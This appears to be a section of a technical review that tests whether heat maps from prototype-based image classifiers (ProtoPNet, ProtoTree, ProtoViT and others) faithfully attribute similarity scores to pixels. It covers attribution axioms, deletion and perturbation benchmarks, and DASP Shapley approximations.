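One might object that no ordinary ProtoPNet contains a shuffling step. The nine-pixel example answers this without one. Keep its first layer as it is, and in the second layer move the single weight of 1 from the top left of the window to the bottom right. The second layer now copies the value diagonally below and to the right of each stop. At the top-left stop, that is the centre of the grid, which holds x₁₁. At the other three stops it lies in the border of zeros. The rows of the latent feature map become

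(x₁₁, 0), (0, 0)

and with the same prototype as before, the heat map is

(1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25, 0), (0, 0, 0)

Both networks have the same layers and prototype and compute the same score for every image. They differ only in the position of one weight, yet their heat maps peak in opposite corners of the image. Moving that weight to either remaining corner of the window moves the peak to one of the other two corners of the image.

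In the modified network, the correct pixel is the brightest, but the map still gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 to three dummy pixels and adds up to 2.25. Dummy and completeness therefore fail even when latent positions and pixels line up perfectly, because the enlargement spreads each value over its neighbours. A better encoder could fix the shuffling but not this spreading.

This pair of networks also shows how the axioms hang together. Linearity and dummy jointly imply implementation invariance, so a map that breaks invariance must break at least one of them. Subtracting the modified network's score from the original's gives a model that always outputs zero, for which every pixel is a dummy. The difference of the two maps has the rows

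(−1, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 1)

If we keep linearity by defining the map of a difference in this way, six dummies get credit for an output that never changes.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance on the ground that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. A supporter of ProtoPNet could answer that an interpretable network should show how it reaches its output, so two networks that reach the same class scores through different prototypes should give different explanations. That seems right for the explanation in terms of prototypes, but it doesn't justify the heat map. The two nine-pixel networks read the same pixel and compare it with the same prototype. They differ only in where they store the value, and a map laid over the photograph presents this storage location as a location in the image.

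The training loss would not change if latent positions drifted out of alignment with the pixels. The penalty for wrong answers depends only on the class scores, and the two extra penalties depend only on the smallest distances, so shuffling the positions changes none of them. Shuffling doesn't affect projection either, because projection picks the nearest latent vector wherever it lies. Any alignment must therefore come from the convolutional layers and the initial weights. Convolutional layers favour alignment because each step draws on a small neighbourhood, which is presumably why the maps often look plausible.

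The same reasoning applies to most later designs, since nearly all of those that Soria and colleagues compare take a maximum. The exception, ProtoPool, subtracts the average similarity from the maximum, and the average doesn't depend on position either. *OPAL* (2026), which makes its channels compete at each position, also ends with a maximum. It calls the image patch at the position of the maximum the "exact evidence" for a channel's contribution, but shuffling the positions would select a different patch without changing that contribution.

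Prototypes that cover several neighbouring positions are a partial exception. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from smaller parts and compares them with latent vectors at nearby positions, so an arbitrary shuffle would separate those vectors and change the scores. Chen and colleagues' definition also allows larger prototypes, but every prototype in their experiments covers a single position. With larger prototypes, the scores depend on the latent vectors' positions relative to one another, but not on where the whole arrangement lies. The map can therefore shift as a block without changing the scores, as long as nothing falls off the edge of the grid.

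## How far do the maps go wrong in trained networks?

The counterexamples prove that a map can fail, but we need measurements on trained networks to know how large the errors are in practice. A map can be false because it highlights the wrong place, such as a branch when the bird's head produced the similarity score. It can also be incomplete. In that case it highlights roughly the right place, the head, and so shows part of the evidence, but it leaves out distant pixels, such as those of the tail, that also affected the score.

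### Three ways to measure a violation

The size of the completeness violation is the difference between the sum of a map and the change in score from baseline to image. For ProtoPNet's map, this number is almost useless, because most of it comes from enlarging the map, and rescaling can remove it without changing where the bright pixels are.

Researchers can also alter pixels outside the highlighted region and measure how the similarity score changes. If we read the region as an attribution of 1 inside and 0 outside, this is an inexact test of sensitivity, because such experiments change thousands of pixels at once, while the axiom concerns one. Suppose we make the same changes one pixel at a time. If the final score differs from the original, at least one single-pixel change must have altered it. But by then the highlighted region may have moved to include that pixel, so its attribution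 may no longer be 0.

A deletion test removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records how fast the score falls. It mainly tests the dummy axiom. Deleting a dummy pixel doesn't change the score, so a map that ranks dummies at the top produces a flat curve, as the map of the nine-pixel network would. The test uses only the order of the pixels, so squaring every value of a positive map would leave the curve unchanged. A deletion test therefore can't detect a violation of completeness.

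None of these measurements covers all four axioms. Testing linearity would require the maps of several models and of their weighted sum. Trained networks rarely have exact dummies, so a flat deletion curve shows only that the marked pixels have little influence.

Comparing the effects of deleting the marked pixels and altering the others can show whether a map is misplaced or incomplete. If it is misplaced, the deletion has little effect and the alteration has a large one. If it is incomplete, both have a clear effect.

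### Deleting what the map marks

In 2023, Xu-Darme and colleagues ran a deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using images of the 200 bird species and a dataset of 196 car models. They compared the enlarged similarity map with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels: SmoothGrad multiplied by the image, and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a version of LRP for prototype networks.

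For each map, they masked the top 0.1% of pixels, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%, each time dividing the remaining similarity by the original. They stopped at 2% because heavily masked pictures look unlike anything the network has seen. Their score is the area under the curve of these ratios, which the table converts into the average percentage of similarity remaining across the range. A value of 100 means that masking had no effect, and lower values are better. In each cell, the first number is for the training photographs that supplied the prototypes, and the second is for test photographs.

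| Network, encoder and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad × image | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 41.0 / 74.0 | 37.0 / 68.0 | 38.5 / 69.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 39.0 / 71.0 | 37.0 / 66.0 | 31.0 / 60.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 45.5 / 88.0 | 34.0 / 70.5 | 30.5 / 68.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 98.0 / 95.0 | 90.5 / 82.0 | 76.5 / 65.0 |
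| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 96.0 / 90.5 | 87.5 / 84.0 | 75.0 / 71.0 |

The enlarged map did worst in all ten comparisons. For ProtoTree, masking the pixels this map marked most strongly still left at least 90% of the similarity on average. PRP found pixels in the same photographs that mattered much more and that the enlarged map had missed.

The result for ProtoPNet on birds is less clear, with 71% of the similarity left on test photographs against 60.5% for PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that they had cropped these photographs to the bird, so even a random guess would often hit something important. On cars, the gap was wider, at 88% against 68%. Their comparison doesn't include a random order of pixels, which would have shown how much better than chance the enlarged map is.

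The table supports comparisons within a row, but not between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, because the two networks convert distance to similarity differently. If ε is 0.0001, raising the squared distance from 0 to 0.01 halves ProtoPNet's similarity. The same increase leaves ProtoTree's similarity, e^(−d), at 99% of its maximum. Deletions therefore look far more damaging in ProtoPNet.

The same difference in formula complicates a finding about how much of an image a prototype depends on. Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletion to 10% of the image, following PRP's order. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the prototypes' average similarity fell below 20% before 2% of the pixels had been removed. ProtoTree needed about 7%, and they inferred that its prototypes draw on larger areas. But similarity falls to 20% at a squared distance of only 0.19 in ProtoPNet, compared with 1.61 in ProtoTree. ProtoPNet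 with VGG-19 also needed about 7%, and since it uses the same formula as ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the difference between those two does seem to come from the encoder.

Either way, these areas are small. Two per cent of the image is about 1,000 pixels, the size of one latent position, even though the receptive field can cover the whole photograph. Removing these pixels destroys most of a match, but this doesn't prove that the remaining pixels are irrelevant.

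Xu-Darme and colleagues also checked for misplaced maps, using the bird outlines included in the dataset. They counted a map as background if less than 5% of its top pixels fell on the bird. By this measure, ProtoTree's enlarged maps showed background for 35.4% of prototypes and 51.9% of test patches. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. A user who trusted the enlarged maps would conclude that about a third of the prototypes had learned branches and sky, but the error apparently came from how the maps were enlarged.

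ProtoPNet showed much less of this. With VGG-19, the enlarged map put 23.3% of test patches in the background and PRP put 16.6%, so some of these matches probably did rely on the background. With ResNet-50, the figures were 8.8% and 8.0%. But ProtoPNet had the advantage of cropped photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that its maps are inherently better placed than ProtoTree's.

A map that highlights the bird may still be wrong. Schlinge and colleagues, who used PRP on three other sets of trained networks, concluded that the strongest relevance typically follows the object's outline. A method that favors outlines would rarely miss the bird, whatever the network had used. The deletion test is better evidence for PRP here because it depends on the network's response.

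### Altering what the map leaves dark

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* instead leaves the highlighted region alone and changes the rest of the image. For each test photograph of a bird, it picks the prototype with the highest similarity score and draws a box around the pixels above the 90th percentile of that prototype's enlarged map. It then uses gradients to search for changes outside the box that lower the score as much as possible. The search takes 40 steps and can change a pixel value by up to 0.4 in total, which is a loose limit if the values run from 0 to 1.

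The next table gives the results for four networks with a ResNet-34 encoder, averaged over three training runs. Box displacement is 1 minus the ratio of the area that the old and new boxes share to the area they cover together. At a displacement of 24%, two boxes of equal size still share about 86% of their area. The column on rivals gives the average number of prototypes from other classes that overtook the chosen one.

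| Network | Similarity lost | Box displacement | Rivals that overtook | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

ProtoPNet's similarity fell by nearly a quarter although nothing inside the box had changed. A worst-case search is an appropriate test of sensitivity, because even one influential pixel with an attribution of zero violates the axiom. The result is less informative about ordinary photographs, where nobody has tuned the background to weaken the match.

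The percentage of similarity lost is also a poor basis for comparing designs. ProtoTree lost only 6.5% of its similarity, but its accuracy fell by 12.1 points, more than any other network's in the table. TesNet measures similarity by projecting latent vectors onto prototypes instead of computing a distance. It remained just as stable when the researchers trained it without its special loss terms, so they suspect that its stability comes from the similarity function.

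The result also depends on the encoder. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet lost 7.0% of its similarity instead of 23.7%, a difference the researchers attribute to VGG-16's narrower receptive field. On the car dataset, with the original encoder, it lost 28.4%.

A proposed correction changes how the network is trained. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region of one prototype blacked out. An extra penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. Half of the training photographs also have one to six random rectangles covered with grey or noise.

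With both measures in place, ProtoPNet's loss of similarity dropped from 23.7% to 1.7% and its box displacement from 24.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76.5%. The random rectangles alone reduced the loss of similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The extra penalty lengthens training by about 40%. ProtoPool's loss of similarity fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

Unlike ProtoPNet's original training objective, this penalty depends on where the latent positions lie. If the pixels behind a match lay outside the highlighted region, blacking out everything except that region would remove them and change the similarity map. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards relying on the pixels that the heat map highlights. But the penalty and the test use almost the same region, so good test results partly reflect what the network was trained to do. A deletion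 test on the corrected networks would be more independent evidence.

In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues ran a gentler version of the experiment on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, with ResNet-50 encoders and the bird photographs. They drew the box from PRP maps instead of enlarged ones, using the 95th percentile, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside it. They averaged the changes over the five most similar prototypes in each photograph.

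| Network | Change in similarity score | Shift of the best latent position (grid steps) | Displacement of the PRP box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 3.7% | 0.24 | 42.8% |
| ProtoPool | 44.0% | 1.73 | 44.9% |
| PIP-Net | 0.03% | 0.01 | 43.5% |

We can't credit PRP with the large improvement from 23.7% in the benchmark to ProtoPNet's 3.7%, because the encoder, the percentile and the type of noise changed as well. Random noise is a far weaker test than a search for the most damaging change.

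ProtoPool's 44% change may be partly due to its formula, which subtracts the average similarity from the maximum. When the two are close, a small change in either makes a large relative change in their difference. ProtoPool's similarity map as a whole changed by only about 10%. PIP-Net's tiny change may make it look better than it is, because it uses softmax scores, which hardly change once they are near 1.

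The last column shows a weakness of PRP. In PIP-Net, the best match stayed at the same latent position with practically the same score, yet the box moved as much as in the other networks. PRP's map therefore changes considerably under noise that barely affects the network's best match. A method that does better than the enlarged map in deletion tests can still give users an unstable map.

### Moving the match itself

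In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) had earlier shown that ProtoPNet can match a bird's head with a stomach. They trained it on the bird photographs with three encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19). They then added noise, too faint for people to see, to raise a prototype's similarity at a chosen place and lower it where the prototype had originally matched. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

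To measure how often this works, they tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on images with such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also cut accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

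This result, which critics often cite against ProtoPNet's explanations, shows that parts with similar latent vectors can look different to people. It isn't evidence that the heat map is misplaced, because after the change the prototype does match best at the stomach's latent position, which the map correctly marks. A map that satisfied all four axioms could not fix this mismatch, because it would explain the same odd score.

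The experiment also gives some support to the map's placement. Hoffmann and colleagues controlled the similarities at the two latent positions by adding noise only at the corresponding places. The benchmark used the same ResNet-34 encoder, and its much looser search outside the box removed only about a quarter of the similarity. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different aims, but it suggests that nearby pixels have far more influence than distant ones in these networks, and so that a map is more likely to be incomplete than to be in an arbitrary place.

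In another experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species with JPEG at 20% quality and left the other 100 species alone. The networks learned to use the compression artefacts, which people barely notice. Accuracy was 80–82% on a test set compressed in the same way, but 45–50% on the original test photographs. The similarity scores of the best prototypes also dropped sharply when the artefacts were missing.

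The heat maps did not show this problem. They marked plausible parts of the bird, but the artefacts covered the whole photograph, including those parts. Nauta and colleagues had shown the same limitation by changing hue and texture. Compressing randomly chosen training images from all species brought the two accuracies to within about two points of each other.

### Networks in which every patch can affect every other

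Most newer prototype networks use vision transformers as encoders. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and updates the tokens in a series of blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token draw information from all the others. The network then compares its prototypes with the final tokens, and the explanation treats each token as if it still described its own patch.

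Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* by training linear classifiers to predict the attributes of a bird's parts. With DINOv3, a recent pretrained transformer, features from the head predicted the wing's attributes almost as well as features from the wing did, and vice versa. Some of this could arise because the colours of a bird's parts are often correlated. But hiding the rest of the bird before encoding substantially reduced the effect, so much of it must come from mixing inside the network. The experiment shows that a token contains information about other parts, but not that a prototype uses it.

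Misplaced maps also seem to occur. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two examples in which ProtoPNet, trained with a DINOv2 transformer, highlights mostly scattered background. Two examples are too few to establish how common this is, and they don't show whether the prototypes rely on the background itself or on information about the bird that attention has moved there.

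Researchers who have run the benchmark on transformers report reassuring numbers. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT, which matches each prototype to a few neighbouring tokens and marks their patches directly, without enlarging a map. With a small transformer called DeiT-Small, ProtoViT lost only 2.9% of its similarity when the search altered pixels outside the box, and its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%. The paper concludes that it is at least as robust as the convolutional designs. (Its comparison gives ProtoTree several of ProtoPNet's figures by mistake, and *ProtoQuant* repeats them.)

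In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller loss of 0.07% for their own network with the same encoder. But the box was displaced by 20.3%, which they blame on inaccurate visualisation methods. ProtoQuant's scores come from a sharp softmax, so a large change before the softmax may change the score very little. If a prototype leads its only rival by 10 units before the softmax, its score is 0.99995. Cutting that lead by 30%, to 7 units, reduces the score by only 0.09%.

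A stable similarity score can be misleading, as it was for InfoDisent, another network in the same comparison. The chosen prototype's similarity fell by only 0.11% and its box moved by only 0.37%, yet the network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%. Pixels outside the box had clearly affected the decision.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, used a stricter test. They passed only the patches of each explained region through the transformer, so that no other patch could contribute, and measured how well the network still classified birds. Because a trained network has never seen isolated regions, they also retrained its last blocks and classifier under the same restriction.

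They then ran two tests on the pixels of 200 photographs. In one, they replaced everything outside a given part with the average colour and measured how much the evidence for that part changed. In the other, they replaced only the part and measured how much of its evidence remained. They also ranked the parts by claimed contribution and by the actual effect of removing them, and correlated the two rankings. The table shows five of the networks.

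| Network | Accuracy: normal, isolated, retrained | Evidence changed when the rest goes | Evidence left when the part goes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9%, 42.6%, 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0%, 35.7%, 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5%, 0.7%, 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8%, 55.9%, 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
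| SOP | 80.5%, 75.5%, 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |

ProtoPFormer is another prototype network for transformers, and PDiscoFormer divides every bird into the same set of learned parts. SOP already encodes its groups of patches separately, so isolation hardly hurts it.

PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy after retraining, so most of its initial drop probably came from unfamiliar input rather than a need for distant patches. The three prototype networks recovered much less. ProtoViT fell almost to chance (0.5% for 200 species), partly because its regions are so small. It reached 44.8% with the larger parts that Tomczyk and colleagues used for their own network.

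Together, ProtoPNet's results on the two pixel tests look like those of a misplaced map. Removing a part left most of its evidence intact, while removing everything else changed the evidence by half. Some of the evidence left after a part's removal may come from the patch of average colour that replaces it, since that patch also has some similarity to a prototype. Tomczyk and colleagues' conclusion that this evidence must come from the rest of the image therefore doesn't quite follow. Their own network, IsoPartFormer, encodes each part separately and still keeps 5.9% of the evidence when a part is removed, which they attribute to the coloured patch. Measuring the evidence on a blank image would show how large this baseline is in the other networks.

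ProtoViT's score for a part barely depended on either that part or the rest of the image. Either each is enough on its own to produce the score, or almost any image gets most of the score. In the second case, classification depends on the small differences that remain, which would explain how ProtoViT can lose only 2.9% of its similarity in the benchmark but nearly all of its accuracy under isolation.

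A floor shared by all parts doesn't affect the rank correlations, because it doesn't change the parts' order. These correlations were low for every network in the table, compared with 0.94 for IsoPartFormer. The claimed contributions still had some value, since removing ProtoPNet's parts in order of claimed importance scored 10.7 points better than removing them in random order, compared with 15.7 points for IsoPartFormer. SOP shows that stopping leakage is not enough, because its evidence came almost entirely from the right patches but did not predict the effect of removing them.

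Average-coloured patches are unnatural, but Tomczyk and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for the prototype networks when they used blur or noise instead. FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds with removable parts, allows a cleaner test because researchers can check a part's claimed importance against a known answer. Janusz and colleagues included it in their evaluation of ProtoQuant.

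The clearest evidence that attention causes the leakage comes from two versions of IsoPartFormer. When Tomczyk and colleagues allowed full attention, removing the other parts changed a part's evidence by 20.4%, compared with 0.0% in the isolated version. With full attention, fine-tuning the last blocks instead of freezing the encoder raised the leakage from 8.2% to 20.4% and cut the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.31. The fine-tuned full-attention model reached 92.6% accuracy, only 0.7 points above the isolated version.

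## Can Shapley values of the similarity score repair the maps?

Exact Shapley values of a prototype's distance would remove every fault that the nine-pixel network exposed. They depend only on how adding or removing pixels changes the distance, so where the network stores a latent vector does not affect them. In that network, the top-left pixel gets −1 because it is the only pixel that reduces the distance, and the other eight get 0. Moving the weight in the second layer does not change these values.

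A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 players, far too many to calculate Shapley values exactly. Wolf and colleagues therefore adapt ProtoPNet to an existing approximation called DASP and name the whole procedure ProtoPFaith. DASP preserves only two of the four axioms and can break the other two. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as complying with all axioms, which is true of exact Shapley values but not guaranteed with DASP.

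### Preparing the network

One of the two changes ProtoPFaith makes to the network is to remove the logarithm, so the last layer receives each prototype's smallest squared distance instead of a similarity. Linearity doesn't require this, and it changes how distance affects the class score. With the logarithm and a weight of 1, a rise in distance from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score by 1.30 points, and a rise from 5 to 10 lowered it by only 0.09. Without the logarithm, the drops are 0.4 and 5. A prototype that is clearly absent now lowers its class's score substantially, whereas before it added almost nothing.

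ProtoPFaith's other change is to use ReLU1 at the end of the feature layers. This function turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and the bounded features make attributions easier to compare across prototypes. ReLU1 has an exact formula for its average output, which DASP requires. Wolf and colleagues say the bound also speeds up training.

DASP requires no training of its own, because it reuses the network's weights. But the network must be trained with both changes, so ProtoPFaith can't explain an ordinary ProtoPNet without retraining it. Wolf and colleagues don't compare accuracy with and without the logarithm.

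The game assigns each set S of pixels a value v(S), which is the distance between the prototype and the closest latent vector when every pixel outside S is set to its baseline. A pixel that brings the image closer to the prototype gets a negative Shapley value. The Shapley values add up to the photograph's distance minus the baseline's distance. For the photograph that supplied the prototype, the first distance is 0, so the sum is the negative of the baseline's distance.

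DASP assumes a baseline of zero, and the colour that zero represents depends on how the images are prepared. Wolf and colleagues normalise the bird and dog photographs by subtracting the average colour of a large image collection, so an input of zero is a brownish grey. They rescale the X-rays to run from 0 to 1, so zero is black in those images.

The last step combines the prototypes' maps. Each class score is a weighted sum of distances, so the same weighted sum of the maps explains it. For networks in which each prototype affects only its own class, Wolf and colleagues also suggest computing one map for the class score and using linearity to work back to each prototype's map. This can't work for a class with several prototypes, because different sets of maps can have the same sum. If a pixel has a class attribution of 5, two prototypes could have contributed 5 and 0, or 2 and 3.

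### Ranking the prototypes

Wolf and colleagues also want to show how much each prototype contributed to the prediction. Let s_k be the distance of the k-th of K prototypes of class c, and a_k its weight. The class score is −a₁s₁ − a₂s₂ − … − a_K s_K, and the softmax divides the exponential of this score by R, the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Taking the logarithm of the probability P turns the division into a subtraction:

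log P(c) = Σₖ Ψₖ, where Ψₖ = −aₖsₖ − (log R)/K

The contribution scores Ψₖ therefore add up to the log-probability. In the warbler example, the two warbler prototypes had distances of 0.1 and 0.5. If the wren also has two prototypes, with distances of 1.0 and 1.4, and all weights are 1, the class scores are −0.6 and −2.4. R is then 0.6395, and its logarithm is −0.4470. The contribution scores are 0.1235 and −0.2765, which add up to −0.1530, the logarithm of a probability of 85.8%.

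The formula includes only a class's own prototypes. ProtoPNet's last layer connects every prototype to every class, so the sum is exact only if all the weights connecting prototypes to other classes are zero.

Ranking prototypes by Ψₖ can also mislead. Suppose the warbler had a third prototype that the network almost ignores (weight 0.01) and that matches the photograph very badly (distance 8). Its Ψₖ would be −0.01 × 8 = −0.08, which is higher than the best match's −0.1, so it would rank first. The original similarities avoid this problem, because a bad match has a similarity near zero and a small weight shrinks the product further.

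Comparing each prototype's distance from the image with its distance from the baseline would fix the ranking. If the baseline image lies at a distance of 3 from the first prototype and 8.1 from the third, their contributions are 1 × (3 − 0.1) = 2.9 and 0.01 × (8.1 − 8) = 0.001. Each contribution is also the sum of that prototype's weighted Shapley map, so the two levels of explanation would agree.

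### Random coalitions as a mean and a variance

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, introduced DASP, short for Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation. It starts from the fact that in a random order, a pixel is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of pixels up to N − 1. Its Shapley value is therefore a plain average over coalition sizes:

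φᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ (average effect of adding pixel i to a random coalition of k other pixels)

where k runs from 0 to N − 1. For most sizes there are far too many coalitions to try, so DASP describes all coalitions of one size by a mean and a variance.

The first layer of a network adds up weighted pixels. Suppose that four other pixels would contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to one of these sums, and that a random two of them are present. The six possible pairs give 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. DASP gets both numbers without listing the pairs. If M pixels have contributions with mean μ and variance σ², the sum over a random k of them has

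mean kμ and variance kσ² × (M − k)/(M − 1)

Here μ is 1 and σ² is 1.5, so the formulas give 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2. (The pseudo-code of Ancona and colleagues uses M + 1 instead of M in the last factor, which makes no practical difference for a photograph.)

DASP then treats the sum as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the network twice, once without pixel i and once with the pixel's contribution added to the mean. The difference between the two output means is the estimated effect of pixel i for that coalition size.

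Suppose the layer subtracts 2 from the example's sum and then applies a ReLU, and pixel i would add 1.5 to the sum. Over the six pairs, the true average output is 0.667 without the pixel and 1.583 with it, an effect of 0.92. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.564 and 1.605, an effect of 1.04. This estimate is about 14% too high because the distribution of only six possible sums is not close to normal. With thousands of pixels, the first layer's sums are usually much closer to normal.

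In later layers, DASP makes the stronger assumption that signals are independent, because it keeps a mean and a variance for each signal but doesn't record how signals vary together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this assumption fails inside a network, where the inputs to one layer are the outputs of the layer before, and they classify DASP as biased for this reason. For example, if two units respond to the same bird's head, their activations rise and fall together as pixels of the head appear and disappear.

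The skip connections in ResNet-style networks illustrate the problem because they add a signal to a processed version of itself. If the processing left the signal unchanged, the sum would have four times the original variance, but DASP would compute a variance only twice the original. Four of the five encoders that Wolf and colleagues used have skip connections.

### Mean and variance of a distance

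Ancona and colleagues gave rules for linear layers, ReLU and max pooling. Wolf and colleagues derive two more that ProtoPNet needs. The first is for ReLU1, which cuts off everything above 1. For example, a signal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a mean of about 0.80 after ReLU1.

The other rule is for the squared distance. Let the L numbers at a latent position be independent and normally distributed, with means μₗ and variances σₗ², and let pₗ be the prototype's numbers. Then the squared distance has

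mean = Σₗ [ (μₗ − pₗ)² + σₗ² ]

variance = Σₗ [ 2σₗ⁴ + 4σₗ² (μₗ − pₗ)² ]

The second formula contains an error as printed. In the variance, Wolf and colleagues reuse the symbol for the expected distance where the vector of differences μₗ − pₗ belongs. For a single latent number with a mean difference of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the expected distance is 0.29 and the correct variance is 0.0432. Putting 0.29 in place of 0.5 gives 0.0167. With more than one latent number, the printed formula doesn't produce a single number, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in the calculations.

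The variance matters because ProtoPNet next takes the smallest distance over all positions. Random variation lowers the expected minimum, since at least one position is likely to be well below its average. If two independent, normally distributed distances both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their expected minimum is 0.72. For 49 such distances it is about −0.12, although a squared distance cannot be negative.

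In a real network, neighbouring positions share most of their receptive fields, so their distances tend to move together. If all 49 distances always moved together, the expected minimum would stay at 1. The independence assumption can therefore make a half-erased photograph look much closer to a prototype than it is.

### Which axioms survive the approximation?

DASP's maps still satisfy linearity. The last layer computes a fixed weighted sum of distances, and the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so combining DASP's prototype maps with the same weights gives exactly its map for the class score.

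DASP also preserves sensitivity. If only one pixel differs from the zero baseline, all the other pixels are zero, so every coalition of them produces the same input and the variance is zero. DASP then compares the network's outputs for two actual images and attributes the full difference to that pixel. The map of the nine-pixel network, where a single pixel is white, is therefore exactly right.

Dummy can fail. Take a network with three pixels that computes

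ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) )

with two separate units inside the brackets. The output is always 0, so all three pixels are dummies. Let all of them be 1, and consider adding x₁ to a random coalition of one other pixel, which is either x₂ or the unused x₃. Both inner units have the same mean, so the means cancel, but DASP treats the units as independent and adds their variances. The outer ReLU then receives what looks like random noise around zero, and its average output is positive. DASP gets 0.244 without x₁ and 0.282 with it. For coalitions of zero or two pixels the effect is zero, so x₁ ends up with about 0.012, and so does x₂. Completeness fails as well, because the attributions add up to 0.025 when the output hasn't changed.

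A pixel that has no connection to the output still gets exactly zero. The failure occurs only when signals cancel inside the network. They rarely cancel completely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is common.

Completeness can fail much more badly when DASP skips coalition sizes. Trying all 50,176 sizes for each of 50,176 pixels would take about 2.5 billion evaluations. Ancona and colleagues therefore suggest a small number of evenly spaced sizes, and Wolf and colleagues used 32 evaluations per pixel. Consider a network that computes

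1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N))

for an image in which every pixel is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as soon as any pixel is present, so each pixel matters only if it comes first, and its Shapley value is 1/N. If size zero is one of the 32 sizes tried, DASP gives each pixel 1/32. For a photograph of 50,176 pixels, the attributions then add up to 1,568 instead of 1. If size zero isn't among them, they add up to 0. All pixels here are equal, so the normal distribution causes no error and the entire discrepancy comes from the skipped sizes.

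No image classifier behaves exactly like this, and a network that responds gradually as pixels appear would have a much smaller error. But the size of the error for a trained ProtoPNet is an open question. Wolf and colleagues do not report the completeness error, which is simple to check by adding up a map and comparing the total with the difference between two distances. Computing that difference takes two ordinary runs of the network. Anyone who trains a network with Wolf and colleagues' published code could run this check.

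Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a correction, used by some estimators, that divides whatever is missing from the total equally among all features. This always brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true Shapley values, but in a photograph it would give a share to every dummy pixel.

### Does DASP estimate Shapley values well?

Approximate values could break an axiom and still be accurate. Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on three networks. The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. With so few features, they could compute exact Shapley values, using 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test samples. The second network classified DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third was LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. For the second and third networks, they estimated the true values by sampling until the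 results settled, which took about four hours for 50 digits.

On all three, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion did. Methods that sample coalitions at random needed many more evaluations to reach the same accuracy. With enough evaluations they overtake DASP, because their estimates converge to the exact values, while DASP's estimates are not guaranteed to. Wolf and colleagues leave out this qualification when they write that DASP has a lower approximation error than all other methods.

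A bird photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a digit, and ResNeXt50 has about ten times as many layers as LeNet-5. The independence assumption can introduce errors at each layer. Wolf and colleagues don't compare their maps with sampled Shapley values, even for a few photographs, so the tests on small networks are the only evidence of accuracy.

The computation is also slow. Wolf and colleagues needed about 90 minutes per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. Their bird networks have 1,000 prototypes. If each came from a different photograph, explaining all the source photographs once would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, on one processor.

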